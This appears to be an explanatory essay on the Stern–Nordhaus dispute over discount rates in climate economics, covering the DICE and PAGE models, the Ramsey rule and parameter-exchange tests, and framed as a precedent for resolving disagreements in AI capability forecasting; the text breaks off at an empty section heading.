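# The Stern–Nordhaus discount-rate dispute as a precedent for AI forecasting

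## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute and the models behind it

The Stern–Nordhaus dispute is a disagreement between economists, at its height in 2006 and 2007, about how fast the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions. Nicholas Stern, a British economist, led a government review that called for deep cuts to begin immediately. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who had worked on the economics of climate since the 1970s, wanted cuts that start small and tighten over the century. Both accepted the climate science and wanted a price on carbon emissions. Their models also had nearly the same form, joining a simplified economy to a simplified climate. Because the models were so similar, other economists could look for the input that caused the disagreement, and most of them pointed to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future goods lose value relative to present goods.

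Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, commissioned the Stern Review in July 2005, and it came out on 30 October 2006. Stern was then head of the Government Economic Service and had been chief economist of the World Bank (Resilience, *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, 2006). Ackerman (2007) noted in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth that mostly takes Stern's side, that nobody would have expected a radical departure from a man with that career. Nordhaus had worked in the field for longer. He published his first models of energy and climate in the 1970s, built the DICE model around 1990, and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

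William Cline's 1992 book *The Economics of Global Warming* reached a conclusion similar to Stern's well before the Review. It covered about three centuries, did not discount people's welfare merely because they would live later, and argued for cutting emissions far below what they would otherwise be. Economists therefore already knew the case for early action at a low discount rate, but the Review was the first to make it with a finance ministry's backing.

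### One tonne of CO2 in DICE

An integrated assessment model joins an economy to another system, here the climate, so that each affects the other. The big climate models that physicists run take a path of emissions as given, and changes in the simulated climate don't affect the economy. *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus 2011) sets out, equation by equation, a model built to include the climate's effect on the economy, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE). The paper uses the 2010 version, which is very similar to the 2007 one. The easiest way to see how DICE works is to follow one extra tonne of carbon dioxide through it.

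DICE has a single world economy, which makes a single good out of capital, labour and technology. People consume the good or invest it. Making it releases CO2 according to

E = σ(1 − μ)Y

where Y is output before any climate losses, σ is the carbon released per unit of output, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents. Ease μ by a hair for one year and one more tonne goes up.

The tonne enters the atmosphere, the first of the model's three carbon reservoirs. Part of it passes into the upper ocean and living things, and from there, extremely slowly, into the deep ocean, while some flows back. The tonne therefore raises the concentration of CO2 for a very long time, though by a shrinking amount. More CO2 increases radiative forcing, a shift in the planet's energy balance towards warming. In DICE, the forcing from CO2 rises with the logarithm of the carbon in the air, so every doubling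 adds the same amount. Forcing warms the surface, which gradually passes heat to the deep ocean, and this delays the full effect. Nordhaus set the parameters so that a doubling of CO2 eventually causes 3.2 °C of warming.

Then comes the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of output, and for Nordhaus the thorniest part of the subject. To a first approximation it is

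D = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is the warming. Output after damage is Y/(1 + D), less whatever the world spends on abatement. Because of the squared term, the same tonne does more harm in a hot world than in a mild one: where that term dominates, an extra hundredth of a degree costs about three times as much at 3 °C as at 1 °C. Going by surveys of the literature, Nordhaus put the losses without any climate policy at 2 to 3% of world output a year by the end of this century. He fitted the function to estimates for 1 to 4 °C of warming and warned that there is very little evidence beyond that.

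What people have left to consume goes into the last equation, which adds up welfare over all the years of the run:

W = Σ L · [c^(1−η) / (1−η)] · (1 + ρ)^(−t)

Here c is consumption per person, L is population and t is the number of years ahead. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future welfare gets less weight only because it is later. Together with economic growth, these two determine the discount rate through the Ramsey rule. The tonne's damage lowers c in every later year by a tiny amount. It also leaves slightly less to invest, which lowers later output and, in turn, emissions.

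The program can search for the paths of investment and μ that maximize W. Abatement also uses up output, and its cost climbs steeply as μ approaches 1, so maximizing W means balancing consumption lost to abatement now against consumption lost to warming later. Nordhaus calls the result an optimal policy.

Both sides ended up quoting the social cost of carbon, which comes from the same models. It is the present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. The models calculate it by dividing the welfare lost to that tonne by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption, which gives a figure in dollars. The figure depends on what the rest of the world is doing at the time. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* reports that in the 2023 version of DICE, the social cost of a tonne of CO2 in 2020 is $66 on the baseline path and $50 on the optimal path, because warming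 does less damage on the optimal path.

Stern's team used the PAGE model, built by Chris Hope of Cambridge University, for its damage estimates. PAGE has much the same structure as DICE, going from emissions to concentration, temperature, damage and discounted welfare. But the user supplies the paths of growth and emissions, and PAGE calculates their consequences rather than finding the best policy. Modellers usually run DICE once with best guesses, whereas they run PAGE many times, drawing new values for its uncertain inputs from a range each time, and average the results. Some of those runs include a catastrophe. In Ackerman's summary, the chance of one starts to rise past a threshold that averages 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, by 10% for each further degree, and the catastrophe reduces output by 5 to 20%. DICE instead includes an estimate of catastrophic costs in its damage curve.

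### Two conclusions from similar models

The Review's headline estimate was that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of losing between 5% and 20% of consumption "now and forever". Stern's team took the whole stream of future damage, discounted it, and asked what permanent percentage cut in consumption, starting today, would be equally bad. Both figures therefore depend on the discount rate, and they can't be compared with Nordhaus's 2 to 3%, which describes a single year around 2100.

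The width of the range comes from what the team chose to count. By Ackerman's account, losses that pass through markets come to 5%. Adding a rough value for damage to health and the environment raises the figure to 11%, and assuming a climate more sensitive to CO2 than in the baseline raises it to over 14%. Giving extra weight to the poor countries that will suffer most could raise it to 20%, a step that Ackerman calls speculation on Stern's part. The Review estimated that it would cost about 1% of GDP to hold greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 to 550 parts per million of CO2, which would avoid most of the damage. On those numbers, the case for early and deep cuts is strong. In *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*, Stern (2026) wrote that the conclusion is "even stronger now".

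Nordhaus's policy follows from how DICE treats the climate. Greenhouse gases in the air count as negative natural capital, and cutting emissions is an investment in which the world gives up some consumption today to have more later. It competes with other investments, such as factories and schools, that also leave later generations better off. If those earn high returns, it makes sense to put more money there first and tighten climate policy as people grow richer and clean technology gets cheaper. The model includes a technology that can replace all fossil fuels. In the 2010 regional version, it initially costs between $230 and $540 per tonne of CO2, and the price falls over time. The carbon price therefore starts low and rises decade by decade, and the emissions cuts deepen with it. The policy calls for some action from the start but puts off most of the effort.

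Stern's social cost of carbon was roughly ten times Nordhaus's, at about $350 per tonne of carbon against about $35. The units are often confused because some economists count tonnes of carbon and others count tonnes of carbon dioxide. A CO2 molecule is 3.67 times as heavy as the carbon in it, so the same estimates are about $95 and $9.50 per tonne of CO2. The Review's own figure was $85 per tonne of CO2, which Ackerman gives as $311 per tonne of carbon. The difference between $311 and $350 is inflation, because the Review used 2000 dollars and Nordhaus used 2005 dollars. The comparison is still a little rough, since the two estimates are for different years and emissions paths. But if recent DICE figures are a guide, changing the path changes the estimate by about a third, far less than the tenfold gap.

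Discounting alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose a flood in 100 years will do £1 million of damage. At 1.4% a year, the rate associated with the Stern Review, that damage is worth £1,000,000 ÷ 1.014^100 today, or about £249,000. At 5.5%, close to the rate in DICE at the time, it is worth about £4,700, so the first figure is some 53 times the second. The present value of the harm from a tonne of CO2 is unusually sensitive to the discount rate because carbon leaves the air slowly and the oceans take a long time to warm, so much of the harm falls on people several generations away.

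Discounting could produce the gap, but that does not establish that it did. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* draws on theoretical work that identifies pure time preference and the assumed impact of climate change as two key determinants of the social cost of carbon. Stern and Nordhaus might have differed on either or both.

### Parameters, structure and cruxes

A parameter is a number that a user can change without rewriting the model's equations, such as ρ, η or ψ₂ in DICE. The model's structure is the equations themselves, including what they leave out. DICE's structure includes having only one good, the dependence of damage on the square of temperature, and the form Y/(1 + D). Nordhaus chose that form so that losses can never exceed total output, and he says it makes the model less useful for studying catastrophe. A reader who objects to any of these structural choices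 can't resolve the objection by changing a parameter such as ψ₂.

Changing parameters is easy in a model like DICE, which is small and published by Nordhaus. Recent versions run in a spreadsheet. Nordhaus contrasts it with IGEM, a model of the American economy with about 4,000 variables for every year and 40,000 lines of code. IGEM is proprietary, and its developer considers it too complicated for outsiders to modify. If Nordhaus's case had rested on something like IGEM, his critics could not have put Stern's numbers into it to see how the results changed, and the argument would probably have remained about whose experts to trust.

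A person's crux is a claim that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. An input can change a model's output a lot without being anyone's crux. Kenneth Arrow, for example, rejected Stern's discount rate but still supported his policy. He used the Review's costs and benefits from the scenario with a highly sensitive climate, and set η at 2 instead of Stern's 1. By Ackerman's account, he found that the benefits of acting exceeded the costs at any rate of pure time preference below 8.5% a year, far above any value anyone had proposed. Arrow and Stern would have disagreed about how much the policy was worth, but no rate that either of them took seriously would have made Arrow oppose it.

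People who forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability now also argue using shared models, in which anyone can change the inputs and see how the predicted date changes. When two forecasters get dates decades apart, they have to work out whether they disagree about a parameter or about the model's structure, and whether knowing this would change either one's mind.

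## How the discount rate is built and why the two sides chose differently

Stern and Nordhaus both took their discount rates from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation ought to save. The formula compares an extra pound of consumption next year with an extra pound now, assuming people will be somewhat richer by then.

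Suppose that everyone consumes c this year. Under the welfare equation in DICE, one more pound raises a person's welfare by c^(−η). If consumption per person grows at rate g, the same person will consume c(1 + g) next year. One more pound will then raise welfare by only (1 + g)^(−η) times as much, which for small growth rates is close to 1 − ηg. Next year's welfare also gets a weight of 1/(1 + ρ), or roughly 1 − ρ. Multiplying the two and ignoring the tiny product of ρ and ηg gives 1 − ρ − ηg, so the extra pound loses value at a yearly rate of

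r = ρ + ηg

The Ramsey rule sets the discount rate at ρ + ηg. A pound next year counts for less because it comes later (ρ) and because the people who get it will be richer and need it less (ηg).

### What the inputs mean

If pure time preference, ρ, is 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living 47 years from now counts half as much as that of someone today, even if the later person is no richer. At 0.1%, the same halving takes almost 700 years. *Stern and his critics on discounting and climate change* (Quiggin, 2007) repeats a remark by the economist Brad DeLong that at 3% a year, someone born in 1970 counts twice as much as someone born in 1995. People born in both years are alive today, so a high ρ discriminates against the young as well as the unborn.

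The elasticity of marginal utility, η, applies to any comparison between richer and poorer people, whether or not they live at different times. Quiggin illustrates it with an average world income of $7,000 when he wrote and a projected $100,000 in 2100. With η at 1, a dollar given up now has to bring people in 2100 at least $14, because they will be about 14 times as rich. With η at 2, it has to bring them at least $204, the square of that ratio. By the same arithmetic, anyone who sets η at 2 ought to favour taking $204 from a person who earns $100,000 today to give $1 to a person who earns $7,000, even if the other $203 is lost, and no government redistributes on anything like those terms.

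The same parameter also measures aversion to risk, and evidence from different fields points to different values. Quiggin cites studies of how workers respond to risk, which suggest a value of about 0.5, and returns on shares, which suggest a value above 1. He describes 1 as the most common choice. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, puts the plausible range at 1 to 4, which makes Stern's value the lowest that most economists would consider.

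The growth rate, g, is a forecast, and ethics has no bearing on it. The Stern Review assumed 1.3% a year, while DICE had consumption per person growing at about 2% over the coming decades. Accounts of the dispute sometimes give Nordhaus's rate as 4.1% and sometimes as 5.5%, with the same ρ and η behind both figures:

| | Growth of 1.3% a year (Stern Review) | Growth of 2% a year (roughly DICE) |
|---|---|---|
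| Stern: ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Nordhaus: ρ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Because η multiplies growth, the faster growth assumption adds 0.7 points to Stern's rate and 1.4 to Nordhaus's. So about a sixth to a third of the 4.1-point gap between Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% comes from a disagreement about economic growth, which is an empirical question rather than a moral one.

### Stern's case for a low ρ

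Stern starts from the premise that a person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives. On that premise, the only reason to give future welfare less weight is that there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. Stern's 0.1% represents the yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

Ramsey held the premise, and so, according to Quiggin, do most philosophers who defend utilitarianism. People do discount their own futures, but they tend to regret it, so the habit is a doubtful guide for public policy. A more serious difficulty is that there will probably be far more future people than present ones, so if ρ is zero, trivial benefits to each future person can outweigh large losses to everyone alive now.

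The second step, from equal weight to extinction as the only reason for discounting, is probably too narrow even on Stern's own terms. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) treats extinction as one of a class of events that would stop a policy from making any difference. An event belongs to the class if its probability does not depend on the policy and what follows it is equally good or bad under every policy. Such an event adds the same amount to the expected value of every policy, so it cancels out when policies are compared. The other outcomes then count only in proportion to the chance that no such event has happened. A plague would not qualify if its toll depended on the size of the population and the policy had changed that size. Extinction caused by warming would not qualify either, because climate policy affects its probability. On this view ρ should be somewhat higher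 than Stern's but, on most estimates of the probabilities, still below the rates that economists infer from behaviour.

Stern had no comparable argument for setting η at 1. Even Michl (2008), who mostly takes Stern's side in *Discounting Nordhaus*, considers that choice more pragmatic than principled.

### Nordhaus's case for matching the market

Nordhaus starts from the return on capital, since cutting emissions has to compete with other investments. At Stern's 1.4%, it is worth spending up to £249,000 today to prevent the £1 million flood a century from now. But £249,000 invested in ordinary capital at 5.5% would grow to about £53 million over the same period, and the people of that time would surely prefer £53 million and a flood. The argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and every generation in between leaves it alone. If people today consume the £249,000 instead, their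 descendants get the flood without the £53 million.

Nordhaus also requires the model's discount rate to fit how people actually behave. If ρ and η are too low, people in the model save far more than real people do, and capital earns far less than it does in reality, so he can't choose the two parameters independently. In his 2007 review of Stern's work, he illustrated this with a real interest rate of 4% and Stern's growth rate of 1.3%. Matching that interest rate would require an η of 3 if ρ stayed at Stern's 0.1%, or a ρ of 2.7% if η stayed at Stern's 1.

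Nordhaus had already changed his values of ρ and η. In the version of DICE that Dasgupta described in *Accounting for well-being* (2006), ρ started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years, and η was 1. By 2007 Nordhaus was using 1.5% for ρ and 2 for η. At 2% growth, the old starting values give a discount rate of 5% and the new ones 5.5%, so the overall rate barely changed. He could halve ρ and double η without a moral argument because both pairs roughly fitted market returns, whereas someone who regarded ρ as a moral weight would have had to explain why their moral views had changed.

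Nordhaus denied that basing the discount rate on observed market returns meant endorsing the world as it is. He compared himself to a marine biologist, who makes no moral judgement about what sea creatures eat. He accused Stern of "Government House utilitarianism", the ethics of a colonial governor who decides what is good for everybody else. Weitzman partly agreed. He thought economists should distinguish their own preferences from other people's, and that Stern had made no real effort to find out what other people preferred.

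The comparison with the marine biologist is limited, because a biologist who describes what fish eat does not go on to say what they should eat, whereas Nordhaus used his calibrated model to calculate a carbon tax. When he calls that tax optimal, he is using the weights he inferred from behaviour as ethical weights, whether or not he intended this.

### A small loss that starts in 2200

Nordhaus's best-known attack on Stern's values, in the same 2007 review, is a thought experiment in which scientists discover a quirk in the climate that will reduce world consumption by 0.1% every year, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. With Stern's values, people today should be willing to make a one-time payment of 56% of a year's world consumption, or about $30 trillion, to get rid of it.

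When η is 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so losing 0.1% of consumption in any year lowers a person's welfare by about 0.001 units, however rich people have become. If the weight on each year's loss shrinks by 0.1% a year, the losses from 2200 onward add up to 0.001 ÷ 0.001, or 1 unit, as of 2200. Nearly two centuries of discounting at 0.1% reduces that to about 0.82 units today. Giving up 56% of consumption for one year (1 − e^(−0.82)) lowers welfare by the same amount. Someone living on $10,000 would have to live on $4,400 for a year so that people with incomes of about $125,000 and rising could avoid losing 0.1% of their income.

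With Nordhaus's ρ and η and the same growth rate, the answer is about 0.016% of a year's consumption, or roughly $8 billion.

Most readers will find $30 trillion absurd, but the example doesn't show whether Stern's ρ or his η should change. Raising ρ to 1.5% and leaving η at 1 lowers the payment to 0.36% of a year's consumption. Raising η to 2 and leaving ρ at 0.1% lowers it to 0.47%. Someone who believes that all generations count equally can therefore keep Stern's ρ and still accept Nordhaus's verdict on the example, but only by giving up Stern's η. The payment is also very sensitive to Stern's guess about the risk of extinction. Halving that risk to 0.05% a year raises the payment from 56% to 84% of a year's consumption. A moral argument may explain why ρ is close to zero, but when losses go on forever, even small differences in ρ can change the payment a lot.

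The example assumes that everyone knows what will happen from 2200 onwards. Quiggin thinks the most plausible criticism of low discount rates is that they rely on effects more than a century away, which people know very little about, though he sees this as a limit of cost-benefit analysis in general. The problem affects the Review. Nordhaus calculates that more than half of the damage in its "now and forever" estimate occurs after 2800.

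### Dasgupta's objection to Stern's η

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, had little problem with a ρ of 0.1%, but he thought η was so low that it would require people today to make huge sacrifices for much richer descendants. To show this, he imagined a risk-free economy in which any investment earns 4% a year and calculated how much of its income it should save.

Under the Ramsey rule, saving is worthwhile until consumption grows at (r − ρ)/η, which is 3.9% a year with Stern's values. In an economy that grows only by adding capital, saving a share s of income produces growth of s × 4%, so the optimal share is 3.9 ÷ 4, or 97.5%. People in Britain were saving about 15% at the time. Weitzman made a similar calculation and noted that with ρ near 0 and η near 1, the share is close to 100% whatever the return. Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, distinguishes Dasgupta's normative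 objection that nobody ought to save so much from Weitzman's descriptive objection that people don't save that much.

Quiggin replied that an endless supply of safe projects returning 4% can't exist, because government bonds would then pay 4%, not 1 or 2%. That is true, but it doesn't help Stern much, because even at a return of 1.5%, Dasgupta's economy should still save 93% of its income.

His other reply, which draws on DeLong, is much stronger. Real economies get most of their growth from better technology, which Dasgupta's model leaves out. In the textbook growth model with steady technical progress and a constant population, the optimal long-run saving rate is capital's share of income times g/r. If capital earns 30% of income, Stern's values give 0.3 × 1.3 ÷ 1.4, or about 28%, and Nordhaus's give about 11%. A saving rate of 28% is high but not absurd. Part of Dasgupta's objection still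 holds, though not his famous figure. In this model people keep saving until the return on capital falls to 1.4%, so a society whose capital now earns 5.5% would have to save unusually heavily for a long time to get there.

The same test also counts against Dasgupta's own position. In his model economy, keeping ρ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 still means saving 49% of income, and lowering that to Britain's 15% would require an η of 6.5.

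A higher η gives more weight to whoever is worse off, which could be people in the future, and Dasgupta did not claim that it must weaken the case for cutting emissions. If consumption fell by 1% a year, an η of 2 with Stern's ρ would give a discount rate of −1.9%, and a future pound would be worth more than a present one. Whether a higher η justifies more or less spending on climate depends on how likely such futures are. Dasgupta complained that the Review hadn't tried other values of η to find out. Stern's team later added some in a postscript that Weitzman called halfhearted.

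### Which market rate?

Matching the market is difficult because there are several market rates. Quiggin gives the historical real return on American government bonds as about 1% a year and on shares as about 7%. With reasonable values of η, the standard theory can explain at most half a percentage point of this difference. Economists call the rest the equity premium puzzle. Nordhaus therefore has to choose which return his model should match, and if he chooses bonds, ρ comes out close to zero.

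In *Close to zero?*, Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2006) argued that critics who called Stern's discount rate "near zero" had mistaken ρ for the whole rate. At 2% growth Stern's rate is 2.1%, or 4.6% with 2.5% inflation, slightly above the 4.44% that ten-year American government bonds were paying at the time.

Stern himself went further, arguing that interest rates show how individuals trade off their own money, usually over no more than 30 or 40 years. They are a poor guide to what people acting together owe to later generations, who can't take part in the market. Private returns also don't subtract the harm an investment does to others, which is the central problem in climate change. He added that a discount rate depends on the path of growth, so economists can't take the rate from the present path and use it to choose between paths as different as a stable climate and a ruined one. If economists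 had to use a market rate, he thought the rate on safe investments was more relevant, because a carbon price would mostly reduce consumption and take little from investment. If he is right, the money would not otherwise have been invested, so it would not have grown into Nordhaus's £53 million.

Michl doubts that market returns reflect society's preferences. In his model, workers save for retirement and leave nothing to their children, and the long-run link between growth and the return on capital depends only on how the owners of capital save. He suggests these owners might be the richest 1 or 2% of households. Calibrating ρ and η to the market then attributes their preferences to everyone. Many ordinary households do leave bequests, so the model exaggerates, but much of the objection still holds because markets give more weight to people with more money and none to people who don't exist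 yet.

### Weitzman on not knowing the rate

Weitzman guessed that most economists would accept a "trio of twos", with ρ at 2%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 6%. He found Stern's reasons for 1.4% unconvincing. But he also thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they let on, and that this uncertainty should lower the rate they use for the distant future.

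Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 6% or 1.4%. One should then average the present values of the future damage at each rate, rather than the rates themselves. The £1 million flood in 100 years is worth about £2,900 today at 6% and £249,000 at 1.4%. The average is about £126,000, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1%, compared with 3.7% if one averages the two rates. The single rate is closer to 1.4% because the 6% case adds almost nothing to the average value. It falls as the damage gets more distant, from about 3.4% at ten years to 1.75% at two centuries, and keeps falling towards the lowest rate that anyone considers possible.

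This result depends on averaging present values. Averaging what £1 invested today would be worth in a century gives the opposite answer, about 5.3%, because the high rate then dominates. Christian Gollier, a French economist, raised this problem, and he and Weitzman later agreed that the rate falls over time once the calculation allows for how much people value money in each case.

Weitzman applied the same averaging to the gap between the returns on bonds and shares. Most integrated assessment models treat damage as a percentage of output, so preventing it pays off most when the economy is doing well, as shares do. That supports a rate like Nordhaus's. But much of the harm will fall on farmland, coasts and wild places, and may have little to do with how fast the rest of the economy grows. If half the payoff moves with the economy, and shares return 7% and safe bonds 1%, the rate for a century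 ahead is about 1.7%. The right discount rate would therefore depend partly on the form of the damage function, and two modellers could disagree about the rate without disagreeing about ethics. Weitzman's main argument for action was that it insures against catastrophe, and that argument is an objection to the models themselves.

His method is easier to justify when the uncertainty is about future returns than when it is about morality. It makes sense to say that capital has an even chance of earning 1.4% or more over the next century, but it is much less clear what it would mean to say that Stern has an even chance of being right about what people owe their descendants.

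### A disagreement on two levels

Stern and Nordhaus disagree about which numbers to use and about what would make a number right. Stern treats ρ as a normative parameter, apart from one empirical guess about the risk of extinction, while Nordhaus treats ρ and η as empirical parameters that together should fit the return on capital. Evidence that would move one of them may therefore be irrelevant to the other. A lasting fall in the return on capital should lead Nordhaus to lower his rate, but would give Stern no reason to change ρ. A better estimate of the risk of extinction should change Stern's ρ, but Nordhaus could ignore it as long as his own values still fitted the returns.

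Economists can agree on how to choose the discount rate but disagree on its value, or the reverse. Dasgupta agreed with Stern that the parameters were ethical but rejected one of Stern's two values. Quiggin derived a rate close to Stern's from bond yields, a method Stern considered second best. Weitzman reasoned mostly from markets and still arrived near Stern's rate for damage a century away. Two economists who use the same discount rate may therefore have different reasons for it, and may disagree again as soon as interest rates change.

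Neither level is settled. In an article from the winter of 2025–26, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, described the weight on future people's welfare as "a purely ethical choice", as Stern does, but did not endorse his value. It found steep discounting of later harms hard to defend, but also thought it unclear how much people today should give up for descendants who will probably be much richer.

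## Locating the disagreement by exchanging parameters

Stern and Nordhaus valued the future with the same formula, so Nordhaus could put Stern's ρ and η into DICE and check whether DICE would produce Stern's carbon price. It did, to within about 3%. That result became the main evidence that the dispute was about discounting, though it supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it.

Locating a disagreement means finding a small set of inputs that, when exchanged, turn each side's result into the other's. Running A's model with B's values for those inputs, and changing nothing else, should give B's result, and the reverse exchange should give A's. The set has to be small because, if the two models have the same equations, giving one all of the other's inputs will always reproduce the other's result without showing which inputs caused the disagreement.

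D(x) is the carbon price from DICE with discounting values x, and P(x) is the price from PAGE. In the dispute, D(Nordhaus's values) was about a tenth of P(Stern's values). The forward exchange succeeds if D(Stern's values) is close to P(Stern's values), which would show that Stern's discounting is enough to produce his price in Nordhaus's model. The exchange would fail if, for example, DICE ignored all damage after 2100, because a low discount rate raises the price mainly by giving more weight to distant damage.

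The reverse exchange succeeds if P(Nordhaus's values) is close to D(Nordhaus's values). This would show that, without Stern's discounting, nothing else in PAGE is enough to keep the price high. The exchange would fail if PAGE included a catastrophe so large and so near that the price stayed high at any plausible discount rate. One exchange can succeed while the other fails, so running only one gives an incomplete diagnosis.

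### Nordhaus's runs of DICE

In his 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus reported three runs of DICE that differed only in ρ and η:

| Run | ρ | η | Return on capital | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of carbon | Emissions cut in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nordhaus's values | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 | 14% |
| 2. Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 2.0% | $360 | 53% |
| 3. Stern's ρ, with η raised to fit the market | 0.1% | 3 | 5.6% | $36 | about 14% |

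The last figure in the table, the emissions cut, follows from the price because in DICE each carbon price corresponds to one level of abatement in a given year. The two figures therefore count as one piece of evidence.

In DICE, Stern's values raise the carbon price about tenfold, to about $350, which nearly matches his own estimate in the same dollars. The effect is this large because DICE treats damage as a share of output. As the economy grows at rate g, the same percentage loss grows with it, while discounting shrinks it at ρ + ηg. The net discount rate is therefore ρ + (η − 1)g. *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon* (Hope and Newbery, 2007) also uses this expression to value damage as a share of each region's output. At 2% growth, the net rate is 3.5% a year with Nordhaus's values but only 0.1% with Stern's, because growth cancels out when η is 1. Losing 1% of output a century from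 now therefore counts for about 90% as much as losing 1% today under Stern's values, compared with about 3% under Nordhaus's.

The recalibrated run, with an η of 3, is the most useful for locating the disagreement. It keeps Stern's ρ, so it treats later generations almost equally, yet the carbon price falls back to $36. Someone can therefore accept Stern's premise about equal regard and still side with Nordhaus, as in the example of the small loss that starts in 2200. The runs show that the gap comes from the combined rate of return, which is low only when ρ and η are both low.

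Many people at the time blamed ρ alone. John Q (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, called it the crucial parameter. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, an earlier version of his critique, used "social discount rate" to mean ρ and concluded that the Review's recommendations depended decisively on setting it near zero. But his own results didn't support that conclusion as he had worded it. In a recalibrated run in the same paper, with ρ at 0.1% and η at 2.25, the carbon price for 2005 was $19.55 per tonne of carbon, barely above the $17.12 in his standard run.

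The mistake was easy to make because standard DICE still had an η of 1 in 2006, the same as Stern's. Nordhaus therefore had to change only ρ to match both of Stern's parameters, and doing so raised the carbon price from $17.12 to $159. Lowering ρ has a large effect if η is already low, but the effect disappears if η rises to compensate.

Nordhaus chose the recalibrated run's η to match the market return, so its agreement with the standard run is not very surprising. An η of 3 is also an ethical choice, since it makes an extra pound worth only an eighth as much to someone twice as rich. The agreement also depends on the growth rate, g. Nordhaus's own values give a discount rate of 1.5% + 2g and the recalibrated ones give 0.1% + 3g, which are equal only when growth is 1.4%. If growth stopped, the rates would be 1.5% and 0.1%, and the recalibrated values would put far more weight on the future.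 The two runs agree for the fairly prosperous future that DICE projects, but the two pairs of values could lead to very different policies if growth failed.

### The exchange in other models

Nordhaus also reported a test that Chris Hope had run in PAGE. Switching to Stern's ρ raised the social cost of carbon from $43 to $364 per tonne of carbon, about the same multiple as in DICE.

Hope's paper with David Newbery, a Cambridge economist, explains how PAGE produces such a figure. The model compares the discounted damage with and without an extra billion tonnes of carbon emitted in 2001, and Hope averages the result over 1,000 runs. With ρ at 0.1%, Hope and Newbery got an average of $330, with a 5–95% range of $65 to $870. Their average is a little below the figure Nordhaus quoted. The Review's own estimate was $312, and Hope and Newbery attributed the difference between that estimate and their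 usual results almost entirely to ρ. Hope's testimony is more credible than most here because he built PAGE and helped write the Review's defence.

Still, $43 is only roughly what PAGE would give with Nordhaus's values, because it comes from drawing ρ from a range of 1 to 3% and η from 0.5 to 1.5, for an average discount rate of 3.5%. It is also a price for 2001 in 2000 dollars. In Hope and Newbery, the social cost of carbon rises by about 2.4% a year, so an equivalent figure for 2015 in 2005 dollars would be roughly $67, nearly twice Nordhaus's $35. On this evidence, the reverse exchange shrinks the gap from tenfold to about twofold. Some of the remaining gap is probably also due to discounting, since 3.5% is still below Nordhaus's rate.

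Exchanging η is messier than exchanging ρ. In the version of PAGE that Hope and Newbery describe, η also determines how much extra weight the model gives to damage in poor countries. At an η of 1, a dollar lost in Bangladesh counts nearly 21 times as much as a dollar lost in the United States. Raising η therefore lowers the social cost of carbon through discounting but raises it through the weight on poor countries. DICE treats the world as a single economy, so η has only the discounting effect there, and the same value does not mean quite the same thing in both models.

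Stern and his team tried Nordhaus's values one at a time in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007), a reply to critics. They started from the Review's central estimate, a permanent loss of about 11% of consumption. Raising ρ from 0.1% to 1.5% cut the loss by 7.8 percentage points, and raising η from 1 to 2 cut it by 7.5. The effects are nearly equal because, at the Review's growth rate of 1.3%, the two changes give nearly the same discount rate, 2.8% and 2.7%. This supports the conclusion from the recalibrated DICE run that the combined rate matters far more than how much of it comes from ρ.

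Either change leaves a loss of a little over 3%, well above the 1% of GDP that the Review gave as the cost of avoiding most of the damage. So each of Nordhaus's values, taken alone, greatly reduces Stern's estimate without reversing his conclusion. However, Mityakov and Rühl (2009) argued in *The Stern Review on Climate Change* that the conclusion no longer holds once the model uses standard parameter values. Nordhaus had already cited calculations by Sergey Mityakov that put the effect of Stern's discounting at a factor of 8 to 16. The factors from DICE and PAGE, roughly 8 to 10, are at the lower end of that range.

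### Why Nordhaus could run the test

DICE's small size made the forward exchange easy, and because Nordhaus put the program on his website, other people could check his runs or try their own. Frank Ackerman and Ian Finlayson had already changed an older version of DICE in 2006. According to Hope and Newbery, they set ρ to zero, revised how the climate responds to emissions and removed the benefits that the model assigned to moderate warming, which together raised the carbon price for 1995 from $6 to $197 per tonne of carbon. Nordhaus probably wouldn't have chosen these changes himself, but Ackerman and Finlayson didn't need his approval to test them.

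The Review was harder to check. Nordhaus complained that its detailed results were "virtually impossible for mortals outside the group that did the modeling" to understand, because a reader would have to take PAGE apart and trace every scientific and economic judgement in it. Dietz and colleagues replied that PAGE was available and could be re-run on request, and that Hope had described it in full. Hope's *Marginal Impact of CO2* sets out the version that the Review used and, according to Hope and Newbery, includes all the equations and default values.

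An outsider could have rebuilt PAGE from the published equations, but that is much more work than changing two numbers in a program someone else has posted. Nordhaus used DICE "to parallel assumptions made in the Review" instead of trying to run the Review's own model. The results from PAGE came from Hope and his co-authors. If Hope had been less willing to publish awkward numbers, there would have been much less evidence from the reverse exchange, putting Nordhaus's assumptions into PAGE.

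The exchange required models of similar form as well as openness. Both models contained ρ and η, so Stern's ρ of 0.1% could go straight into DICE and mean the same thing there. Both also produced a social cost of carbon. Without that shared figure, it would have been hard to tell whether one side's result had turned into the other's, because the Review's headline loss of consumption has no direct counterpart among DICE's usual results.

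### How much a match can establish

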